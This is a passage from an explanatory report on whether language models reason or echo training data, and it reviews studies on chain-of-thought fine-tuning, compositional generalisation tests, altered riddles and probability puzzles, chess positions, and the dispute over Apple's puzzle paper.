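A solution can satisfy this condition if it regularly restates everything that the remaining steps depend on. Nadgir and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 50,000 equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. One set of solutions listed only the operations: subtract 10 from both sides, divide by −4, subtract 13, divide by 2. Another also gave the current equation after each operation, starting with −4(2x + 13) = −132. The results on new equations, in per cent, were:

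| What the model learned to write | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | 56.4 | – |
| Operations | 58.7 | 16.6 |
| Operations and the current equation | 97.3 | 0 |

Examples that listed the operations were hardly better than examples that gave the answer straight away. All the examples were correct, so the difference comes from their content. The best ones were also the most repetitive, since they restated most of the equation at every step.

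The greater length of solutions with equations doesn't explain the gain. When the researchers cut the training set with equations to 24,536 examples, so that it had no more tokens than the other set, accuracy stayed almost the same. Accuracy held for problems with up to 12 operations, the longest in training, and then fell considerably. Seeing every kind of step in short examples was not enough here to maintain accuracy on longer problems, perhaps because longer equations also contain unfamiliar expressions.

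The same method worked on stories in which people move objects around and the model has to track who believes what. After fine-tuning, models that restated the situation after every event answered 86.6 per cent of the questions correctly. Models that repeated each event and noted only what it changed got 43.8 per cent, though their solutions were about as long. The test had only 252 questions about 63 stories.

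### Surviving a corrupted step

Writing the equation often also made the model easier to derail. While the model solved a problem, the researchers sometimes replaced its next operation with a random one, such as dividing both sides by 5. This doesn't change the value of x, but the model has to undo it or work around it. The results for what appear to be 1,000 test problems were:

| Chance of a random operation at each step | What the model wrote | Correct answers | Of these, with at least one random operation |
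|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Operations and equations | 333 | 88 (26.4%) |
| 20% | Operations | 473 | 309 (65.3%) |
| 30% | Operations and equations | 190 | 65 (34.2%) |
| 30% | Operations | 428 | 340 (79.4%) |

The percentages are shares of the correct answers, not accuracy on the disturbed problems. At 20 per cent, the model that wrote equations solved 245 problems in which no random operation occurred. It normally solves 97 per cent, so there were probably about 250 such problems. That leaves about 750 disturbed problems, of which it solved 88, or about 12 per cent. By the same estimate, the model that wrote only operations solved about 41 per cent of the disturbed problems.

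Corrupting a model's written steps does little harm if the model gets its answer mostly from the original problem, so it would be wrong to conclude that the second model reasons more robustly. This model was barely more accurate with steps than without. When the researchers disturbed it, up to 35 per cent of its correct answers followed steps that don't lead to them, compared with at most 3 per cent for the model that wrote equations.

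However, the model didn't ignore its steps completely. Random operations lowered its accuracy, and most of its correct answers still followed valid steps. Some of these steps may have been easy to produce, since a model can follow "multiply by 3" with "divide by 3" without knowing the equation.

The model that wrote equations clearly used them. When the researchers inserted an equation from a different problem, the model tended to switch to solving that problem. For the same reason, an error in one equation usually spread to the next. Some of the model's fragility may also come from unfamiliar numbers, because a random division can leave fractions like 64/5, which were presumably rare in training. Nadgir and colleagues recommend restating the equation at moderate intervals, as a compromise between accuracy and robustness. They see the two models as points on a spectrum from pattern recognition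 to reasoning.

### How far back do larger models look?

Nadgir and colleagues then tested whether larger models also reason mostly from recent text. They let two Qwen3 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, attend only to the question and a limited number of their most recent tokens. The smaller model reached 75 per cent of its normal accuracy with these windows:

| Test | Recent tokens available | Normal length of a correct solution | Share of normal accuracy with random earlier tokens instead (%) |
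|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70 | about 1,000 | 0 |
| MATH-500 | 400 | about 4,000 | 2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 900 | about 6,000 | 27 |

The larger model needed windows of 40, 400 and 600 tokens. So most of what these models need for the next step is in the question or the last few hundred tokens. The science questions in GPQA-Diamond required more context than the school mathematics in GSM8K.

The comparison with random tokens is less informative than it looks, because a model without access to the sentence it is writing would struggle with any task. The window also blocks only direct access to older text. In a transformer with many layers, a recent token's internal state can contain information from tokens that have already left the window. And the test measures how trained models behave, so it can't show whether they learned to reason this way because their training text had the same structure.

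### Which documents influence reasoning answers?

Researchers can also start from a model's answer and look for the training documents that influenced it. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) does this for two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. It ranks 5 million pretraining documents using influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of an answer would have changed if a given document had been left out of training. Each model was tested on 80 questions, half of them factual and half simple mathematics.

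The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55 per cent of the smaller model's factual questions and 30 per cent of the larger one's. For the mathematics questions, the researchers found the answer only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. Lower-ranked documents in the collection did contain some of these answers, as well as results of individual steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions.

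The influential documents for mathematics tended to show a method. When the task was to find the slope of a line through two points, documents that explained how to do this in formulas or code were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the smaller model's 20 questions and all 20 of the larger model's. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question usually influenced the others, even though the numbers differed. This suggests that the models had learned a procedure rather than recited answers.

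The evidence covers only easy problems, which the models could solve at least 80 per cent of the time. The 5 million documents were also a small sample of the pretraining text, and the researchers did not include fine-tuning data. They admit that the models might instead rely on rare documents that the sample missed, but think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

A more basic problem is that influence functions may not find the right documents. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this by training small models with and without the sentences that support a particular fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France. They then examined the facts that only the model trained with those sentences had learned. They used a method closely related to Ruis and colleagues' to rank the ten most influential sentences for each fact. Overall, only 19 per cent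 of these sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66 per cent mentioned just one. Most of the sentences were relevant, but they often didn't contain the fact itself.

So when an answer is missing from the top of such a ranking, that is weak evidence that the model didn't use it. The difference between facts and mathematics is harder to dismiss, because Ruis and colleagues ranked documents for both in the same way. But the check used small models, with at most a few hundred million parameters, and nobody has run a similar check for reasoning questions on models as large as Cohere's.

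Experiments that change the training data give more direct evidence. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained models on abstract data generated by simple procedures before training them on ordinary text. This improved the models' later training on language, code and mathematics, although the abstract data contained no facts about the world for them to recite.

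## How do problems unlike the training data expose echoing?

Problems unlike the training data expose echoing when a model has learned everything it needs to solve them but still answers with a familiar pattern. These tests are easiest to interpret when researchers write the whole training set themselves, because they know exactly what it leaves out. In the best-known test, models failed almost completely on a new combination of operations they had mastered. But those models were trained on only two operations, and models trained on more varied examples often pass similar tests.

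### Two operations on strings of letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models from scratch on an artificial set of problems called DataAlchemy. They published the first version in August 2025 and have since added larger models and further tests. (This is a different group from the one that measured decorative steps.)

Each problem is a string of letters followed by the names of two operations. F1 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, going back to A after Z. F2 moves the first letter to the end. The model writes the string that results from the first operation, then the final answer. For APPLE, the two orders give:

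- F1, then F2: APPLE → NCCYR → CCYRN
- F2, then F1: APPLE → PPLEA → CCYRN

The answers are the same but the steps differ, so a model that does the operations in the wrong order writes a wrong step but still gets the right answer.

Two operations can form four combinations. On combinations from their training data, the models got 100 per cent of problems completely right. On new combinations, the results were:

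| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Correct steps (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 100 | 0.01 |
| F1 F2, F2 F1, F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| F1 F2 | F2 F1 | 0 | 100 |
| F2 F1 | F1 F2 | 0 | 100 |

In the first two rows, the models carried out the first operation correctly and then gave a wrong answer. Even the 0.01 per cent is probably luck. F1 and F2 both turn a string like ANAN into NANA, so it doesn't matter which one the model applies. Of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, 26 have this property, or about 0.006 per cent.

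In the last two rows, the models wrote the steps in the order they had learned, regardless of the order in the problem, and the answers were right only because the order doesn't matter. To confirm this, the researchers added F3, which reverses the string. F2 followed by F3 turns APPLE into AELPP, while F3 followed by F2 turns it into LPPAE. Models trained on one of these orders and tested on the other got no steps and no answers right.

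In one failure, a model trained only on F1 followed by F2 had to apply F1 twice to HUSP. F1 shifts each letter 13 places in the 26-letter alphabet, so applying it twice should give HUSP again. The model correctly wrote UHFC after the first step, but then followed its training template, naming F2 as the next operation and moving the U to the end to give HFCU.

### Answers cut or padded to the trained length

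The models also stuck to the lengths they had learned. After training on strings of four letters, they failed every problem with two, three, five or six letters. Given the five letters IGLLQ, one model answered with the four letters TYYV instead of TYYDV.

The number of operations had a similar effect. A model trained to apply F1 twice was asked to apply it once to AABD. The correct answer was NNOQ, but the model wrote eight letters of working and then answered AABD, the result of applying F1 twice. The researchers also fine-tuned two existing models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 14 billion, on problems with two operations. Both scored 100 per cent on problems with two operations and zero on problems with one. On problems with three, Llama scored zero and Qwen 0.26 per cent.

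Models did somewhat better on new string lengths when the researchers joined training texts together and cut them into pieces, which exposed the models to a range of lengths.

In the format tests, the researchers randomly inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the problem. With 5 per cent noise, the fine-tuned Llama model's accuracy fell from 100 to 32.3 per cent, and the Qwen model's fell to 10.0 per cent. At 30 per cent noise, both were close to zero. These figures are hard to interpret because many of the changes affect more than the format. Deleting a letter from APPLE produces a different problem, and deleting the name of an operation changes how many steps the problem needs. Inserting a meaningless token among the letters makes the right answer unclear. Changes to tokens other than the letters and operations reduced accuracy less, as we would expect if much of the drop came from changing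 the problem.

### Two readings of a quick repair

Fine-tuning on a tiny amount of the missing data (a fraction of about 0.00015) was enough to repair the failures on new combinations. If this is a fraction of all four-letter strings, it comes to roughly 70 examples.

Zhao and colleagues call such fine-tuning a patch. In their view, it slightly widens the range of problems familiar to the model, but the model still can't handle problems outside that range. They report that larger models learned the added combination faster but failed just as badly outside it.

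The repair may also be evidence against recitation. Seventy examples can't supply the answers for hundreds of thousands of strings, so the model must have learned or already known a rule that works on strings it hasn't seen. In a related experiment, models trained only on F1 F1 learned F2 F2 from a similarly small share of examples, although F2 was new to them.

The two readings are compatible, because a model can apply an operation to any string and still not apply it every time its name appears. A better test would repair one missing combination and check whether others improve too, but with only four combinations, there are few others to check.

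### What the bound proves

Zhao and colleagues support their account with a theorem, which limits how much worse a model can do on test problems than on its training data:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B × √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

B is the largest possible loss on one problem, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted risk that the statement is false. Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible problems. Suppose 60 per cent of the training problems have one step and 40 per cent have two, while the test has equal numbers of each. If the problems are otherwise the same, Δ is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. With answers scored as 0 or 1, B is 1, and the middle term allows 20 percentage points of extra error.

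Because this is an upper limit, it guarantees that a model can't do much worse on similar problems, but it doesn't imply that the model must do badly on different ones. For example, the learner that knows the carrying rule gets three-digit sums right after seeing only two-digit ones, even though the two sets share no problems and Δ is therefore 1.

Once Δ reaches one half, the theorem's bound is uninformative, because the middle term, 2BΔ, is at least B and no error can be larger than B. In the tests on new combinations, none of the test problems occur in the training data, so Δ is 1 and the theorem allows an error of up to 200 per cent. A more careful derivation replaces 2BΔ with BΔ, but when Δ is 1 this still allows every possible score.

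The last term has a different problem because the proof assumes the model was chosen before the training examples were drawn, whereas training picks a model that fits those examples. Suppose a learner stores the answers to 10,000 random three-digit sums and is tested on random three-digit sums. Its training error and Δ are both zero, so with δ = 0.05 the formula gives a maximum error of 1.2 per cent, but the learner has no answer for almost 99 per cent of the 810,000 possible sums. Measuring the first term on examples held back from training would fix this.

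A second theorem in the paper does predict failure, with a model's chance of success falling exponentially as the number of new elements in a problem grows. But its proof assumes that each new letter, operation or combination multiplies the chance of success by a factor below 1, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The case for a limit on reasoning therefore depends on the experiments.

### Too narrow a diet?

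Goedecke's blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* argued that the model in the paper's first version, with about 600,000 parameters, was too small to support any conclusions about reasoning models. The revised paper largely answers this objection. Models with up to 3 billion parameters failed in the same way, and on a new combination the fine-tuned Llama model scored only 8.5 per cent and the fine-tuned Qwen model 0.01 per cent.

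But a larger model can't make up for information missing from the training data. In some of the tests, F2 never appeared in training, so no learner could have known what it meant. In others, the models trained on strings of the letters A to M and were then tested on strings of N to Z. To a model trained from scratch, letters are arbitrary symbols with no order, so it can't work out what F1 does to letters it has never seen as input.

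The test on F2 F2 is less fair than it looks. Both operations occur in both positions in training, but in the three training combinations (F1 F1, F1 F2 and F2 F1), F2 in first place is always followed by F1. So a model can solve every training problem that starts with F2 by the rule "after F2, apply F1", without using the name of the second operation. For APPLE with F2 F2, this rule gives the correct first step, PPLEA, but then CCYRN instead of PLEAP. That would produce correct steps and wrong answers, as in the table. Training on more strings wouldn't help, because they would fit this rule as well as the intended one.

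The models did follow a template, but their training data did little to favor the general rule. A person would probably guess the general rule, because people expect a name to mean the same thing everywhere. Limited training data is a weaker explanation for the failures of Llama and Qwen, since both had already been trained on a great deal of text in which names work that way. But their fine-tuning then gave them a lot of practice with a shortcut, through about 3 million examples from the narrow set (24,000 updates with 128 examples each).

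### New combinations after varied training

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, ran a similar test with six operations. In one version, each operation replaces letters according to its own random table. They trained small, three-layer models on 80 per cent of the possible sequences. The models that learned to write out every intermediate string were nearly perfect on the remaining 20 per cent, for sequences of two to six operations.

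The two-operation case is the closest to DataAlchemy. If no operation occurs twice, there are 30 ordered pairs, and a model sees about 24 of them in training. Each operation is followed by several different ones, so a model can get the right answer by reading the second operation's name but not by following a rule like "after F2, apply F1". The comparison isn't exact, because DataAlchemy's hardest tests apply the same operation twice and these tests don't.

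Models had to write out the steps to solve new sequences of the random tables. Those that gave only the final answer scored zero, whatever the length of the sequence. They often seemed to do well with ordinary string operations, such as sorting the letters or picking the most common one. Pruthi and colleagues found that this was because many sequences of these operations compute the same function. For example, picking the most common letter gives the same result whether or not the string is sorted first. Applying DataAlchemy's F1 and F2 in either order also gives the same result.

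The researchers controlled how many test sequences had an equivalent in the training set. On new sequences of six operations, answer-only models scored 0.4 per cent when none had an equivalent, 10.0 per cent when half did, and 78.2 per cent when all did. The result depends on counting two sequences as equivalent if they gave the same output for as little as 1 per cent of random inputs. When the researchers required 95 per cent, partly equivalent sequences remained in the supposedly new test set, and models scored 84 per cent on it.

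Other experiments also suggest that variety matters more than quantity. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, studied models that translate sentences into logical formulas. In a standard test, phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects in training, and the model must then handle sentences where such a phrase is the subject, such as "The pizza in the oven burned". Small transformers usually fail this test, but they did better when the training sentences contained more ways of building a noun phrase, even though the amount of data was about the same. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports that for image models, the number of distinct combinations in training mattered more than the number of images. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reports that variety can slow learning at first,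 so its benefit may appear only after long training.

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) also found direct evidence that a network can reuse an operation. In *Assign and Add*, they trained small transformers on clock-style addition in which a number appears either directly or as the value of a variable. The models solved new pairings of variables and numbers, and the same part of the network did the adding whether the number appeared directly or as a variable.

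### Is it enough to learn each operation alone?

Models usually need some practice at combining operations, as well as at each one separately. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 string functions. A language model fine-tuned on worked solutions to chains of three functions scored only 4.8 per cent on new chains of four. Further training with rewards for correct final answers raised the score to 14.8 per cent when the practice problems used single functions, and to 42.6 per cent when they used chains of three.

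In another of their experiments, a model trained with fine-tuning alone scored 83 per cent on chains of three it had practised and 22 per cent on new ones, a pattern much like DataAlchemy's, though less extreme. Adding reward training raised these scores to 98 and 55 per cent. A likely reason is that fine-tuning shows the model fixed solutions, while reward training lets it try different ones and reinforces those that work. Reward training helped most when its chains didn't overlap with those used for fine-tuning.

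Results on mathematics are similar. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69 per cent on separate skills after reward training, but mostly failed when a problem required two of those skills together. *Composition-RL* (2026) instead trained models on pairs of linked problems, in which solving the second requires the answer to the first. This raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40.3 to 69.4 per cent for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58.5 to 78.4 per cent for one with 30 billion.

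It is less clear how much practice a model needs. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that training with rewards extended a model's skill from two linked problems to between three and five, but only if its fine-tuning data had included some linked problems. Without them, rewards brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part. The paper notes that other researchers have taught models to combine skills through rewards alone.

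Goedecke also objected that DataAlchemy involves no reasoning, because the model only follows a fixed procedure and never has to choose between approaches. Under this report's working definition, following a procedure counts as reasoning if it also works on new problems. But Goedecke did identify a gap, since DataAlchemy can't show whether a model can search for a solution.

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied the number game Countdown, which does require search. After reward training, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had seen in training, and found expressions with structures they hadn't used before. This success is hard to explain as copying whole solutions, but the models remained weak at expressions where most of the operations are on the right-hand side, such as 20 − (3 × (4 + 1)).

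### Sixty times as many steps

The strongest result on length comes from Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*. They trained a transformer with 59.5 million parameters to execute programs in MicroPy, a small programming language that can in principle express any computation. The training programs were random and meaningless, and none took more than 128 lines to execute. People wrote the test programs, which included binary multiplication and a solver for small logic puzzles. The longest took 7,552 lines, about 60 times the limit in training. The model made no errors in about 225,000 lines.

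The design explains much of this success. MicroPy has a small, fixed set of rules, and the random programs covered all of them in many contexts. After each finished part of a calculation, a program deletes the intermediate steps and keeps only the result, so the model's input never exceeds 4,096 tokens. A long execution is therefore a long series of familiar steps, much like a new path through one of the graphs in the previous section. The model was also trained on a large amount of data, about 490 billion tokens, or more than 8,000 per parameter. Xu and colleagues trained only one such model, so we don't know how reliably the method works.

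Without such help, models still have difficulty with problems longer than those in training. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) tested transformers on modular arithmetic with sequences twice as long as any in training. The transformers scored close to chance, with or without a chain of thought, even when the training sequences varied in length. Pruthi and colleagues' step-by-step models also did well only when the number of operations was close to the number in training.

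The main designs compare as follows:

| Experiment | Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 3 combinations of 2 operations | The fourth combination | 0.01% correct |
| Pruthi and colleagues | 80% of the sequences of 6 operations | The other 20% | Nearly perfect with written steps |
| Kong and colleagues | Chains of 3, from 24 functions | New chains of 4 | 4.8% after fine-tuning, 42.6% after rewards on chains |
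| Xu and colleagues | Random programs of up to 128 lines | Human-written programs of up to 7,552 lines | 100% correct |

These experiments differ in too many ways to prove that variety alone explains the results. But they show that transformers can sometimes combine known steps in new ways. DataAlchemy's failures still show what models do after narrow training.

### What a sound test must control

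The training data must contain enough information to solve the test problems, but researchers disagree about how much is enough. Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a test is fair only if a simple learner that stores every operation with its possible inputs could pass it. Moisio and colleagues consider this too strict, since a good learner should go further than a lookup table. A weaker requirement is that every operation occurs in training, in every position, and next to enough different neighbours. Researchers can also check whether a cruder rule, such as "after F2, apply F1", fits all the training examples. If it does, a failure shows which rule the model learned, but not that it was unable to learn the other one.

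The test problems must also compute different functions from the training problems. Two different lists of operations may compute the same function, as F1 F2 and F2 F1 do. Running all the combinations on many random inputs reveals most of these cases, and the researchers can then put equivalent combinations together in either the training set or the test set. Scoring the steps separately from the answers catches many of the remaining cases.

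A test should change only one thing at a time, because a longer string, a longer list of operations and a longer chain of thought are different challenges. Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, point out that a long input can be trivial and a short logic puzzle may need many steps. A test that changes the format has to keep the problem and its correct answer the same.

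Results from a single training set can't show that models have a general limit. Researchers need to train models on, say, 3, 10, 30 and 100 combinations, with the total number of examples fixed, and repeat each run several times. If accuracy on new combinations rises with variety, the failures came from the narrow training. If accuracy stays near zero however varied or long the training is, the evidence for a limit in the models is much stronger.

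## Do the strongest models of 2026 still echo?

The strong models of 2026 still echo, mostly on easy questions that resemble famous ones, and more often when they answer without a chain of thought. Models also proved theorems that year that nobody had proved before, which they can't have done by recitation. Most tests of echoing used models from early 2026 or older, so it is less certain that their results apply to the newest models.

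### Making the remembered answer wrong

Outsiders can't see what the leading models trained on, so they can't write problems that are certain to differ from it. But they can take a problem that a model almost certainly knows and change it so that the remembered answer is wrong. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains that if a small edit changes a question's meaning, a model that works out its answers should change its answer, while one that relies on memory may give the old one. By the same logic, a paraphrase shouldn't affect a model that reasons, but it may confuse one that recognises the question by its wording.

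The best-known early test of this kind was *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), in which Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave GSM8K problems new names and numbers. Scores fell when only the numbers changed, and fell much further, by up to 65 per cent, when the researchers added a remark that sounded relevant but wasn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis.

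Newer models still make similar mistakes. *ReverseMath* (2026) reverses known problems so that the solver must find a different quantity, and finds that models sometimes give the answer to the original problem. In one case the original answer was 20 and the new one was −1. The model correctly calculated 100 − 101 = −1, wrote that a number of feet can't be negative, and then wrote 100 − |−1| = 20. That expression actually equals 99, so the 20 seems to come from the original problem rather than from the arithmetic. Such errors were more common on older problem sets like MATH-500 than on recent ones like the 2025 AIME. We would expect this if models had seen the older answers more often, although the sets also differ in other ways.

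*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on famous probability puzzles. They got nearly all of them right, but scored over 20 per cent lower on average when the same puzzles appeared in disguise. One test used the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door with no prize behind it, and the contestant may switch to the third. Switching is the right choice in the classic version. The researchers changed the rules so that it was wrong, and several models still recommended it. (For example, switching always loses if the host offers it only to contestants who have already picked the prize.)

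Models can get altered problems wrong for reasons other than recalling a stored answer. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) used 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which the solver works out the rules of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. After the researchers removed some examples, three leading models still gave answers that the remaining examples couldn't support. The models may have memorised the published solutions or guessed from what they knew about more common languages.

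### Riddles without a trick

For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each. This works because they are only three people, a grandfather, a father and a son. The altered version has four fish, so there are four people. A model that still answers "grandfather, father and son" is wrong, because three people with one fish each would leave one over.

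The researchers asked nine models all 60 questions, ten times each. The models answered 84.9 per cent of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7 per cent of the altered ones. In contrast, 100 people recruited at Princeton University did better on the altered versions, answering 80.5 per cent correctly, compared with 50.5 per cent of the riddles. In 90.8 per cent of their wrong answers to altered questions, the models had looked for a trick.

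The researchers also gave each model the first 40 per cent of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The last column shows how many riddles each model completed almost exactly.

| Model | Real riddles (%) | Altered riddles (%) | Originals recalled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
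| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |

Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the real riddles and worst on the altered ones. In general, the better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and miss the altered version. This is good evidence of echoing. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized as many riddles as Opus and still got 86 per cent of the altered ones right, so a model that has memorized a riddle can still account for a change in the question.

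The comparison with people is less fair than it looks. The researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, which happened in only eight of 600 trials, so most participants had no remembered answer to repeat. Their scores show that the altered questions are easy, but not how often someone who knows the original would be fooled by them. Many of the altered questions also still end with "How is this possible?", which suggests a trick where there is none. However, the graders accepted unusual answers that made sense, such as saying that the cowboy who arrives on Sunday and leaves on Monday has a horse called Sunday.

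A bigger limitation is that some models may have reasoned before answering. The paper says they answered without a chain of thought, but the researchers switched off thinking only for Qwen and left the other models at their default settings. Google's Pro models normally think by default, which may have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro. Thinking can't fully explain its result, though, because Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 47 per cent of the altered riddles right under the same conditions.

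*The Carwash Test, Part II*, an informal test by the blogger chorrocks, suggests that thinking makes a large difference. The question is whether to walk or drive to a carwash 100 feet away. Models tend to recommend walking, as they would for any other short trip, but the car has to be there to get washed. All the GPT models failed with thinking off, and all except GPT-5.4 passed with it on. One question is weak evidence, but only the thinking setting changed, so many of these failures come from answering without thinking first.

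### Chess positions that nobody plays

Chess allows a more gradual test, because researchers can estimate how familiar a position is without seeing the training data. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave models 500 positions of each of three kinds:

- familiar positions, which occur at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players
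- less familiar positions, which result from ten random moves by each side and don't occur in the database
- unfamiliar positions, with both kings and up to ten other pieces per side placed on random squares

Claude Opus 4.6 proposed illegal moves in 2.2 per cent of the familiar positions, 17.0 per cent of the less familiar ones and 72.0 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. Gemini 3 Flash proposed fewer, but its rate rose in the same way, from 0.2 to 8.2 to 51.6 per cent. Both models ran with the least reasoning their settings allowed. Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their strongest evidence that the models failed to generalise, because the rules of chess are the same in every position.

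However, the rules may be harder to apply in the random positions. The player to move can already be in check there, which is rare in common openings and makes most moves illegal. The researchers also counted unreadable answers as illegal moves. These made up 14.4 per cent of Opus's answers, or nearly half of the moves counted as illegal. The overall pattern stayed the same when the researchers used a second notation that each model had also supplied, so unreadable answers can't explain all of it.

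GPT-5 played chess much better with more reasoning. The researchers measured how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as 1,000. Moderate reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss from about 51 to 12 in familiar positions and from about 850 to 299 in unfamiliar ones. A loss of 299 is still very poor, roughly equivalent to giving away a knight with every move.

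Reasoning cut the loss by 77 per cent in familiar positions but only 65 per cent in unfamiliar ones, even though GPT-5 used five times as many tokens on the unfamiliar ones. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought mainly amplifies what the model has memorised. This seems too strong. Almost no one has seen these random positions, so memorised moves would be of little use in them, yet reasoning still removed about two thirds of the loss. A better explanation is that GPT-5 could apply the rules to new positions, but slowly and unreliably.

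Newer models also try to fit new games to familiar templates. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two models from 2026 tried to work out the rules of games they had never seen. In a game about reflections, GPT-5.5 noticed the mirror effect but then kept comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi instead of acting on that observation.

### The collapse in Apple's puzzles

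The most public dispute about reasoning models began in June 2025, when Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper on how these models fail at puzzles. The researchers tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that they could make harder step by step. They chose puzzles over mathematics tests because the tests' answers may have leaked into training data.

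In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

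The models did well on easy versions, did worse as difficulty increased, and eventually failed almost completely. In the Tower of Hanoi, they reached that point at around eight disks. As they approached it, they began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method didn't help.

A comparison between puzzles suggests that familiarity matters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing with more than two pairs may be rare on the web, but they had no access to the training data to check this.

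Critics objected both to the tests and to the conclusion. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, made three main points:

- **Some puzzles had no solution.** With a boat for three, six or more pairs can't cross the river, but the researchers had counted these cases as failures.
- **The answers were very long.** At about 10 tokens per move, 13 disks need some 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that the models were allowed. One model had said that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long.
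- **The models knew the method.** When asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one. Lawsen ran only a few trials.

Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues dropped them from a revised version of their paper, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They replied that most models already failed at the three-pair River Crossing puzzle, which can be solved.

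The length limit explains much less. A solution for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit. Shojaee and colleagues also found that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40 of 255. A model that only stopped early would have given a correct but incomplete list of moves.

The program is weaker evidence than it seems, because many textbooks and web pages contain programs for the Tower of Hanoi. A model could recite one, as Shojaee and colleagues pointed out when they rejected the use of tools. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, an essay in Communications of the ACM, sided with Apple but conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight disks.

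In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still struggled once there were about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did even worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly.

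In River Crossing, by contrast, the model reliably got 100 actor-agent pairs across in a boat for four. This version has a simple solution in which one pair stays with the boat and fetches the others one pair at a time. That takes 197 crossings and never separates an actor from their agent. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where there is much less room for error. So the number of moves alone is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

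### Small errors or a missing method?

A model's score on the Tower of Hanoi can collapse suddenly as disks are added, even if the model hasn't run out of reasoning ability. If it gets each move right 99 per cent of the time, it will complete the 31 moves needed for five disks without an error in 73 per cent of cases, but the 255 moves needed for eight disks in only 8 per cent.

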